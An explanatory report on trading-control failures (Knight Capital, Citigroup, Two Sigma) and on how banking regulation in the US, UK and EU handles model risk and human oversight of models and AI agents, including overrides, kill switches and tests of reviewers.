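Knight lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors were also affected. In 37 of the shares, Knight made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

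Knight's staff were watching the system and intervened, but they tried to repair the router before disconnecting it. The SEC found that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Assuming the positions grew at a steady rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. Following an instruction such as "disconnect if the account exceeds its limit and nobody can explain why within a minute" takes far less expertise than finding a seven-year-old fault in a live system, which the staff had to attempt while the unwanted positions were growing.

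Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### The British rules and Citigroup

Britain kept Regulation 2017/589 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the PRA have their own rules requiring suitable trading limits and systems that prevent mistaken orders. Both regulators used these rules against Citigroup's London broker over its trading on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the timeline.

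| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the firm's own orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | A trader who wants to sell $58 million of European shares starts entering the order and types 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for value |
| 08:56 | The software displays 711 warnings about a $444 billion order, and the trader dismisses those that allow it |
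| 08:56 | A final message gives the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicks "OK" |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm begins to sell, and 284 alerts about large orders appear within six seconds |
| About 09:01 | An index of European shares outside Britain is just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position in the risk system |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the orders after several attempts |
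| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the desk that was covering for the first |

The order was more than 7,600 times too large, but the trader had some reason to think it was correct. A data feed was unavailable, so one field on the screen multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price. That field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

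The warnings were badly designed. Only 18 of the 711 lines were visible at once, so the trader had to go through 40 screens to read them all, but the software let the trader dismiss them without scrolling. The order also triggered a soft block on its total value, but because market data was missing, that warning showed only that the value "cannot be found".

According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 warnings came from hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of the order. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Such a block would have cancelled the whole order. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. Temporary limits, like temporary overrides,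 need expiry dates.

Even so, automatic controls rejected or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion. The algorithm was also spreading its sales over the day, so the firm had sold only $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. The firm lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it more than that, about £61.6 million in total according to the Bank of England.

The same person made the mistake, approved it twice and then found it. The staff responsible for monitoring didn't find it. The covering desk was busy with clients' questions about the falling market and checked newswires for the cause. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

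The trader caught the error at 09:07 because they expected the risk system to show a long position of $1.075 billion and instead saw a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. None of the earlier warnings made the trader compare the order with what they intended. A confirmation box that required them to type in the intended value, and rejected the order if it didn't match, would probably have caught the error earlier. The case also supports ESMA's refusal to exempt trading that a person approves, since $189 billion of mistaken orders reached the algorithm after this trader approved them.

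Citigroup added a hard block of $4 billion on baskets within two weeks and cut the limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. An order ten or twenty times the intended size could pass the basket limit, so the firm still depends on its other controls and on people to catch such a mistake.

### British supervision since then

In August 2025, the FCA published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The review aimed to assess their compliance with RTS 6 and identify weaknesses and good practice. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that the firms' self-assessments had improved. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists the weaknesses,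 which included outdated documents, inconsistent testing records, and uneven technical knowledge among compliance staff. At some firms, it was also unclear who was responsible for particular trading controls, which could delay the decision to disconnect in an emergency like Knight's.

Ten firms are too few to show how common these problems are across the industry. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the review introduced no new rules, but the FCA used attestations (formal confirmations that a firm will meet the requirements) with two of the ten.

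The FCA's 2026 reforms mostly concern matters other than trading firms' duties to test, limit, monitor and stop their algorithms, which are in RTS 6. New rules on transparency in share trading took effect on 31 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA advances package of equity market transparency reforms* (2026). The FCA has also proposed moving provisions of RTS 7, on trading venues, into its handbook and revoking RTS 8, on market-making agreements, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* explains.

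## Meeting model-risk and AI rules on human judgement

An order limit can block a €150 million purchase that should have been €15 million, but it does nothing about a wrong forecast. Banking supervisors treat wrong forecasts as part of model risk, the chance that a model's errors or misuse will harm a bank. They expect bank staff to challenge models, correct outputs where necessary and record the corrections. For a few financial uses, the EU's AI Act goes further and legally requires systems to be built so that a person can override or stop them.

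None of this requires a portfolio manager to change a particular forecast. The model-risk guidance is written for banks and some large investment firms, so it doesn't apply to an independent fund. From here on, the invented fund therefore belongs to a large bank.

### Binding law, expectations and guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced US model-risk guidance dating from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models may also need it.

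SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, for example by validating a model in its own way. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, such as using an unchecked model that exposes the bank to losses it couldn't bear.

The new guidance applies to a neural network that forecasts returns. It doesn't apply to generative AI, which produces text and other content, or to agentic AI, which takes actions with little supervision, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. The guidance would therefore not cover a trading system in which a language model applies written rules, even though a manager can read those rules but not a neural network's weights. The bank has to decide for itself how to control such a system.

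The OCC announced in its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the three supervisors would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still only planned in July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The FDIC has published a request of its own, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

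Britain's equivalent is the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to British banks, building societies and PRA-designated investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The principles cover all of these firms' models, including those used only for business decisions. As a supervisory statement, SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules, but firms have more reason to follow it than American banks have to follow SR 26-2. The PRA expects firms to assess themselves against the principles every year, report shortcomings to the board and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

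| Text | Whom it concerns | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7, 2011 to April 2026 | American banks | Guidance, now withdrawn |
| SR 26-2, from April 2026 | American banks, mainly above $30 billion in assets | Guidance without enforceable standards |
| SS1/23, from May 2024 | British banks and similar firms that use their own capital models | Supervisory expectations |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 for the uses described below | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | Binding law |

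### Challenging the model

The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve said effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 keeps the principle and calls for much the same qualities, under the names expertise, independence and organisational standing.

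A manager who cuts the pump purchase isn't providing effective challenge, because she changes one position without changing the model, and her pay may depend on the result. The bank's validation team, which checks models independently of the people who build them, would take up the wider problem by asking how often executives leave companies in the portfolio, how far the shares then fall, and whether data on departures would have improved past forecasts.

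The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a booklet for bank examiners that reprints much of the 2011 guidance, warns about challenges from a model's users. Users concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay, and they rarely object to an output that favours them. A fund manager, for example, will probably question a model that has just lost money and leave alone one that has made money by luck, though both may be equally overfitted. The 2011 guidance therefore told banks to consider users' motives and to seek criticism from outside the business line. SR 26-2 encourages users to raise questions and mentions conflicts of interest between teams, but drops the warning about users' challenges.

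The two American texts differ in other ways that affect human judgement.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | People who neither build nor use the model, and have no stake in its approval, generally validate it | Challengers need enough independence to stay objective, but the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method, changes and data justify |
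| Use before validation | With documented reasons and extra controls | Possible for an urgent business need, with limits on use or closer monitoring |
| Monitoring | Covers changes in products, clients and markets, and includes an analysis of overrides | Covers the same changes, with no passage on overrides |
| Adjustments | Acceptable if the bank justifies them and can show that "conservative" ones really are | One possible response when a model stops performing as expected |

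The change on independence is smaller than it looks. Under the 2011 guidance, supervisors were already meant to judge independence by actions and outcomes, rather than treat it as an end in itself. The booklet suggested looking for cases in which validators had got a model changed. British firms with their own capital models have less freedom, because the PRA expects them to give validators a separate reporting line from developers and model owners.

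Dropping the yearly review could do more. Suppose a bank has 600 models and 12 validators who each work 50 weeks a year. If they review every model annually, they have one week for each. If the bank decides that only 100 models are material, they can spend six weeks on each of those, which is enough time to rebuild a backtest and count the attempts behind it. But the bank itself decides which models are material. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on how much business relies on a model and what the bank uses it for, and an immaterial model may need little more than an entry on a list and some monitoring. A bank with hundreds of billions in assets could easily class the model behind a €500 million fund as immaterial, even though that model would matter to the fund's clients.

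SR 26-2 also relaxes what is expected of models without a theory. In 2011, the agencies wanted published research and sound industry practice to generally support a model's design and logic. They now accept that, for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theoretical construction. This suits the developers Svetlova and Arnoldi met, who couldn't name a financial theory in their algorithms. Comparison is the better substitute. In the fraud-detection experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, SHAP charts made reviewers more confident but not more accurate. Comparing the neural network's forecasts with a linear regression's, and both with what happened, produces evidence that a validator can check.

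### Correcting the output

Supervisors have long accepted that people will correct models. The 2011 guidance, in the part the OCC reprinted, said that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output. It treated these overrides as a sign that the model had limitations or wasn't performing as intended. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved results, the model probably needed revising or rebuilding.

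A portfolio manager whose overrides always made money might expect a bonus from her trading firm, but a bank examiner would ask why nobody had built her knowledge into the model.

The examiner's reasoning works when the manager keeps overriding the model for the same reason. If 12 of the manager's 40 overrides in a year concern executives who are leaving, the bank could buy data on departures and train the model on it. It needn't wait to learn whether those 12 overrides made money, which could take years. The reasoning is weaker for a true broken-leg case, such as a factory fire that happened an hour ago. A fund can have several of these each year, all different, and no revision of the model would have accounted for them.

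The frequency of overrides is ambiguous on its own. A manager who overrides 60 of 400 forecasts has a rate of 15%, and the 2011 guidance set no threshold for a high rate. Without her recorded reasons, a validator can't tell whether the overrides reflect a weak model, an unusual year or her own dislike of being told what to buy.

SR 26-2 leaves all this out, so a bank that stopped analysing its overrides would not be departing from anything specific in the guidance. The closest remaining passage covers models whose design relies heavily on expert judgement. For these, the Federal Reserve recommends comparing outputs with outcomes to assess the quality of the judgement. A bank with a paper portfolio can already make the same comparison for overrides. But a validator can no longer cite a specific sentence in the guidance when a trading desk refuses to log its overrides.

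The OCC's booklet went further on overlays than the 2011 guidance did. Examiners were to look for policies on reviewing, approving and backtesting overlays, and banks were to report a model's results with and without them. The booklet also warned against using an overlay as an excuse not to improve the model. The OCC withdrew the booklet on the day SR 26-2 came out. The new guidance mentions overlays only briefly, as a possible response when a model deteriorates and in connection with models bought from suppliers.

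Some of the discarded advice is still worth following, particularly on caution. The 2011 guidance accepted "conservative" adjustments but told banks to define and measure the conservatism, because an adjustment that looks cautious may not be. Suppose a fund owns €15 million of the pump maker's shares and is short €15 million of a competitor's. If both shares rise or fall by 10%, the gain on one position cancels the loss on the other. If a nervous manager cuts the pump holding to €5 million, the fund is betting against the industry and loses €1 million when both shares rise by 10%. The guidance also noted that heavy use of such adjustments can lead people to disregard a model's output altogether, after which the corrections become habitual.

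### Documenting the correction

SS1/23 has the most detailed treatment of corrections. The Bank of England uses the term "post-model adjustment" for overlays, overrides and any other change to a model's output where the model doesn't adequately reflect a risk or an uncertainty. It expects firms to have one process for such adjustments across the whole firm, and the documentation should include at least:

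- a clear justification for the adjustment
- how to calculate it, and when to reduce or remove it
- a trigger that sends the model for validation and repair if the adjustment goes on too long

An independent reviewer should then assess the adjustment, in more depth if it is more important. The reviewer checks that the adjustment is still relevant to the portfolio, that the reasoning makes business sense, that the data behind it are sound and that the resulting figures are plausible. The reviewer also looks for the reason the adjustment was needed, which may be a fault in the model that needs fixing. If the model or portfolio is material, the adjustment needs approval at an appropriate level, such as senior management or a risk committee.

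Reports must show the results with and without the adjustment. If a British bank set aside €80 million for loan losses and added €12 million for heavy energy users, it would show its directors both €80 million and €92 million, so they could see how much of the total rests on judgement. If the same €12 million appears three years running, they can ask why nobody has fixed the model. The PRA expects firms to treat recurring adjustments as possible evidence of a flawed model design.

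The principles suit a loan-loss overlay that a committee reviews every quarter, but they fit a trading override less well. The definition, read literally, covers the pump cut, because the manager changed the model's output to account for a risk it didn't reflect. But a fund with 200 overrides a year can't send each one to a risk committee in the hour before orders go out, and a committee that tried to review them all would soon start approving them without reading them.

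The PRA wants firms to apply the principles in proportion to what is at stake, which suggests that a bank could approve a type of correction in advance. For example, it might let managers cut any proposed purchase by up to two-thirds because of company news, provided they log the reason and the expiry date. Validators would review the log every quarter. A larger cut, or one for another reason, would need a second signature. The PRA hasn't endorsed this arrangement for trading desks, so a bank would need to be ready to defend it.

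Any assessment of materiality also has to consider the combined effect of overrides. Cutting one purchase from €15 million to €5 million moves 2% of a €500 million fund. Fifteen such cuts in force at once would leave €150 million, or 30% of the fund, allocated differently from the model's recommendations. Each cut alone would look too small for independent review, but together they would amount to a different investment strategy.

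When one model's output is an input to another, adjusting the first can also affect the second. The PRA expects firms to assess this effect and to tell the second model's owners and users. An investment fund has this arrangement because its optimiser uses the forecasts. If the manager corrects the pump maker's forecast, her log entry should also show how the optimiser allocated the €10 million.

Models that retrain themselves need a similar record. SS1/23 calls for tests when small automatic changes add up to a material one over time, including comparing the outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes. Without this, a bank can't tell whether an override from March is still needed in September, because six rounds of monthly retraining may have removed the fault it was meant to correct.

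### Being able to override and stop: the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets binding rules on human oversight, but only for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It doesn't cover trading, portfolio management or lending to companies. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

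The example in the table below is a bank that buys a system to score applications for personal loans.

| Clause | What the system must allow | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Effective oversight by people while the system is in use | A loan officer can see and act on a score before the bank answers the applicant |
| 14(2) | Prevention or reduction of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The officer can catch a refusal that discriminates against the applicant |
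| 14(3) | Oversight that matches the system's risk, autonomy and context, through features the supplier builds in, steps it specifies for the user, or both | The supplier adds a review screen and specifies which cases need a second look |
| 14(4)(a) | Understanding of the system's abilities and limits, and monitoring for anomalies | The officer knows that the system has seen few self-employed applicants |
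| 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias | A note on the review screen reminds the officer of it |
| 14(4)(c) | Correct interpretation of the output | The officer can tell whether a score of 620 means a 2% or a 20% chance of default |
| 14(4)(d) | A decision not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer approves an applicant whom the system would refuse |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervention, or a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system safely | The bank switches the system off and sends applications to staff |
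| 14(5) | Confirmation by two people, for certain systems that identify people by their bodies or faces | Not relevant to credit |

The supplier has to make oversight possible, and under Article 26 the bank has to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14(4)(d) gives those people the ability to override the system but doesn't require any overrides. An officer who agrees with the system 1,000 times in a row may be complying or may have stopped reading the applications, and a reviewer can't tell which from the count alone.

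This law also differs from model-risk guidance in its purpose, set out in clause 14(2). Article 14 protects the applicant's health, safety and rights, while SR 26-2 and SS1/23 mainly protect the bank from its own models. An override can therefore serve Article 14's aim even if it costs the bank money. When a loan officer approves an applicant whom the system refused because of a mistaken record, the value of that decision doesn't depend on whether the borrower is profitable.

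The pump manager therefore falls outside Article 14, but a bank can still use its clauses as a checklist for trading models. Clause 14(4)(c) would be hard to meet with a neural network that nobody can explain.

### Stopping systems that act by themselves

American supervisors have begun to look at generative and agentic AI but have not written rules for it. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate such systems. The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the term federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence in general. The framework covers market activities as well as lending and payments, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), and leaves non-generative models to the existing model-risk guidance.

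The OCC's framework creates no new duties, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will still read it to get an idea of what examiners will ask. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the risk depends mainly on what a system's actions could lead to, how independently it acts and how well people oversee it, and less on its technical sophistication. A simple program that can send orders may therefore need tighter control than an advanced language model that only drafts research notes.

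For uses with serious consequences, examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A person who is allowed to stop a trading agent but sees only its completed trades lacks information. A junior employee who sees a bad order coming but needs a director's permission to stop it lacks authority. Someone who receives 500 proposed trades an hour has 7.2 seconds for each, and so has little practical ability to judge any of them.

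Under the framework, checking a system once may not be enough if its answers vary between runs or its supplier keeps updating it. The neural network in the invented fund gives the same forecast for the same inputs until somebody retrains it, but a language model may not. A validator who approved a language model in January therefore can't assume that the bank is still using the same system in June.

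Examiners had started asking about these matters before the framework appeared. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about "kill switches" and human oversight during routine examinations. By October, the three agencies were also asking how banks approve and track AI agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and the agencies declined to comment or didn't respond. If the accounts are right, an American bank with a trading agent should prepare answers about stopping it, even though SR 26-2 doesn't cover the agent.

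### One cut under several sets of rules

The record that the manager needs for her pump cut depends on where the bank is and what kind of model produced the forecast.

| Bank and model | What applies to her cut | Record of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Large American bank, neural network | SR 26-2, as guidance on the model | Nothing specific, though monitoring results and an entry for the model in the bank's inventory would be normal practice |
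| American national bank, language-model agent | The bank's own controls, which OCC examiners may assess with the help of their framework | Enough to trace what the agent proposed, who changed it and why |
| British bank with its own capital models, either kind of model | SS1/23, as supervisory expectations | Justification, method of calculation, conditions for removal, trigger for repair, and results with and without the cut |
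| Bank in the EU, either kind of model | Not Article 14, because trading isn't a listed use | Nothing under Article 14 |

The third row covers the case where the bank runs the fund itself. A separate asset-management company in the same group might fall outside SS1/23, so the bank would need to check which legal entity owns the model. In Britain and the EU, the binding rules on order limits and kill functions apply to the algorithm that executes the €5 million purchase, whatever the manager thought of the forecast.

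The fund's override log already records most of what the PRA expects, including the reason for the cut and its expiry date, and the paper portfolio shows the results with and without the cut. The manager would need to add the name of whoever reviewed the cut.

She would also need a rule for when to repair the model. The bank could, for example, call in its validators after five cuts for the same reason within a year. If that reason were executives leaving, the validators could test whether data on departures improve the forecasts enough to justify buying the data.

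## Testing whether required intervention works

A bank can keep every record that British supervisors expect even if its manager approves every model output. Rules requiring human judgement may widen the ML-practice gap by making managers correct more outputs, or narrow it by pushing banks towards simpler models that give managers less to correct. Approval may also become a formality, with the manager recorded as the decision-maker although the model's output determines every decision.

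### How firms have responded to rules

There is little evidence that rules make people correct more outputs. Svetlova and Arnoldi mention such rules, but nobody they quote describes correcting an output because of one. The closest evidence is the experiment with trade-credit lenders, who departed more from the model's credit limits when they had a slider for changing them. No regulator had asked for the slider, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of convenience than about the effect of rules.

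The evidence for simpler models is no stronger. The bank that went back from AI to rule-based systems for credit decisions fits the pattern, but the employee who described the change didn't attribute it to regulation. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of reported uses. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, often hundreds, so the result is harder to read than a linear regression. British firms hadn't gone back to models that a person can follow line by line, although the survey covered all their activities and not just trading.

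A developer told Svetlova and Arnoldi that regulatory compliance would give traders an excuse to rely on AI output, in effect predicting that approval would become a formality. A trader who loses money by following a compliant system can say that the firm had approved it, while one who loses money by overriding it has to defend the decision alone. Even a trader who trusts her own judgement slightly more than the model's may therefore prefer to leave the output unchanged. But Svetlova and Arnoldi didn't observe any traders doing this.

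British supervisors have seen some firms introduce AI tools before deciding how to govern them, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to challenge a decision or pass it to someone senior. In October 2026, the FCA asked for meaningful human oversight rather than box-ticking, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

### What firms say about their own systems

In the 2024 survey, which gives a baseline, 34% of firms using AI or planning to use it within three years claimed a complete understanding of their AI technologies, and 46% claimed a partial one. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. Explanation tools evidently hadn't given all firms a complete understanding, since 81% of those already using AI had some method of explaining it and 64% used Shapley values. Firms rated their own understanding,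 so the 34% may be too high.

Its successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. The closest figure on understanding comes from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report.

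| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 118 firms | 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full survey |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Firms' understanding | 34% complete and 46% partial, for all their AI | 24% in-depth, for third-party systems only |
| Share of AI that third parties supply | 33% | 39% |
| Autonomy | 2% of AI uses made decisions fully autonomously | 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy |

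The fall from 34% to 24% doesn't show that understanding declined, because the later figure covers only bought systems, which firms already understood less well. The two figures on autonomy aren't comparable either, since one counts uses of AI and the other counts firms.

The 2026 results suggest that firms write policies more readily than they check systems. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of the firms that completed the survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported periodic reviews. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important third-party systems.

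These percentages are shares of firms, and the ten largest users accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The share of systems that somebody monitors could therefore be well above or below half. The survey was also voluntary (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), and firms with poor oversight had little reason to take part.

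### Why people stop checking

Automation bias can lead even a diligent reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose a model makes 5 serious errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who accepts everything makes 5 mistakes. A careful reviewer who catches 4 of the errors but wrongly rejects 1% of the sound outputs makes about 11. If the firm counts every mistake equally, it will prefer the reviewer who accepts everything. For careful checking to make sense, the firm has to give a missed error more weight than a needless rejection.

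Adding alerts can make this worse. If software flags 90% of the serious errors and 5% of the sound outputs, it raises about 54 alerts per 1,000 outputs. Only 4 or 5 of those alerts identify serious errors, so someone who dismisses every alert is right about 92% of the time. People who learn this from experience stop reading alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. For half of the alerts to be correct, the firm would have to cut false alarms from 5% of sound outputs to about 0.45%, and software that strict would probably miss more of the errors. At Citigroup, the trader who dismissed warnings about a $444 billion order was also using a badly designed screen.

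### The case against oversight duties, and for them

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 policies that let public bodies use algorithms as long as people oversee them. The research he reviews suggests that people are generally bad at this, since they accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and explanations don't reliably help. The requirement therefore makes a faulty system look acceptable to the public without making it safer. If the system then harms someone, the public body and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

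Green would require a public body to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit both to public review.

His argument applies more directly to consumer lending than to trading. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant is harmed. A loan officer's ability to override scores under Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't help that applicant if the officer never notices when scores are wrong. A trading firm loses money when its own model is wrong, so it has more reason to check whether its reviewers are any good. That incentive is weaker when the losses fall on clients.

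One argument for keeping a person involved is accountability. If a named manager can stop a model, clients and supervisors know whom to question, and she has a reason to find out what the model does. This works only if she has the time and authority to act. Otherwise, she becomes the scapegoat Green describes. In the 2024 survey, 72% of firms assigned accountability for AI uses to executives, 64% to developers and data scientists, and 57% to the business staff who use the systems. Most firms named at least three people or bodies, so each could assume that another was watching.

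Rare disasters provide a stronger argument for human review. Suppose a reviewer costs €150,000 a year, and each year has a 2% chance of an error that would cost €50 million. The expected loss is €1 million a year, so the reviewer is worth her salary if she stops at least 15% of such errors. She might go decades without encountering one, and her overrides would look useless the whole time. An automatic limit would be cheaper for errors the firm can define in advance, so her job would be to catch the ones nobody anticipated.

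People also know things that aren't in the data, such as the news about the pump maker's executive. The experiments on overrides suggest this knowledge helps most where the model has little information.

This is all consistent with Green's demand for evidence. The argument from rare disasters depends on the reviewer catching at least 15% of them, so a firm has to test whether she does.

### Who answers for a strategy that a machine wrote

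Deciding who should answer for trading rules also becomes harder when a machine derives them. Borch's *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading* (2022) examines this problem, drawing on 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading. It compares systems that follow human-written rules with systems that derive their own through machine learning.

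One of his concerns is knowledge risk, the harm that can come from using certain knowledge or lacking it. The other is the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone (the principal) delegates decisions to an agent who may have different goals and knows more about the work. A fund's clients delegate to the firm, the firm's managers delegate to its researchers, and the researchers delegate to an algorithm.

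When a researcher writes the trading rules, a manager can ask what each rule is for, and the researcher knows the answer, even if they might hide a weakness. Borch found that people lack insight into how and why some machine-learning systems produce their rules, so the researcher may not know either. He concludes that this worsens principal-agent problems and changes their form, and that the risks related to knowledge change most when markets shift dramatically.

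The manager may pay researchers according to their models' measured results, because she has little else to judge them by. That gives the researchers a reason to improve those results.

AI agents extend the same chain. According to Legal 500, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November 2026 that delegation was not new, nor was the risk that an agent's goals would diverge from its principal's. He didn't call for new regulation, but he stressed governance, transparency and accountability.

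### Two Sigma's unauthorised changes

A case at Two Sigma, an American hedge fund firm that manages more than $60 billion, shows what can happen when a firm doesn't control who may change its models. On 16 January 2025, the SEC announced a settlement with two of the group's companies. The SEC alleged that employees had noticed vulnerabilities in the firm's investment models and that the firm took four years to address them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). An employee could, without authorisation, change the parameters of live models, which are the settings that help determine their forecasts.

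The companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and had voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations, which included breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers.

On 11 September 2025, the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma employee. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), it accused him of manipulating models that the firm used to make investment decisions for clients, so that he could collect millions of dollars in pay. Federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment the same day. The alleged fraud lasted from November 2021 to August 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Two Sigma took four years to fix the vulnerabilities in its models and finished before the settlement, so staff must have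 noticed them by January 2021 at the latest. The firm therefore had at least ten months to fix them before the alleged changes began.

Prosecutors say Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after approval, and that the firm paid him about $23 million for the year, as the newsletter Securities Docket reports. When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. If so, he still had access after his employer had reason to remove it. The firm fired him in 2024. The indictment charges him with one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, according to the law firm Foley (2025).

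No court has yet tested these allegations. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. He has denied wrongdoing and blamed the losses on weak oversight and disputes between the firm's co-founders, according to Hedgeweek. The SEC also alleged weak oversight at the firm, so he may be right about that even if the charges are true.

Prosecutors put the clients' losses at $170 million, or less than 0.3% of the money the firm manages. Random swings in returns could easily hide a loss of that size across the whole firm, though it would have been more visible in the funds that bore it. An override log wouldn't have helped either, because changing a parameter alters the model's proposals, so the paper portfolio reflects the same tampering. Firms therefore need to supervise the people who can intervene in a model as closely as the model itself.

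### Tests that a firm or supervisor can run

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors in the model's outputs and see whether she finds them. A tester might give a company the wrong share price, reverse the sign of a forecast or leave out a recent profit warning. Software blocks the planted cases after her decision, so none leads to a trade. If she stops 24 of 40, her detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%. The tester also has to count the sound outputs she stops, because a reviewer who rejected 60% of all outputs at random would get about the same score without detecting any errors.

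Planted errors have to be rare, or reviewers will expect them and read more carefully than usual. If one in 200 outputs contains a planted error, a test with 40 errors needs 8,000 outputs. A loan officer who reviews 100 applications a day would get through these in 80 working days, but a portfolio manager who checks ten forecasts before each round of trading would need 800 rounds. The firm has to test the portfolio manager in a separate exercise, with many errors planted among old forecasts. This can show whether she is able to recognise errors, but not whether she is alert to them during normal work.

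A supervisor can use the firm's records alone to compare the time available for review with the time needed. If the pump manager has time for about ten proper checks before orders go out, and the firm claims that she reviews all 60 trades the model proposes, the claim is false. The supervisor can also test the claim against the software's timestamps. If they show 60 approvals in 12 minutes, she spent an average of 12 seconds on each trade.

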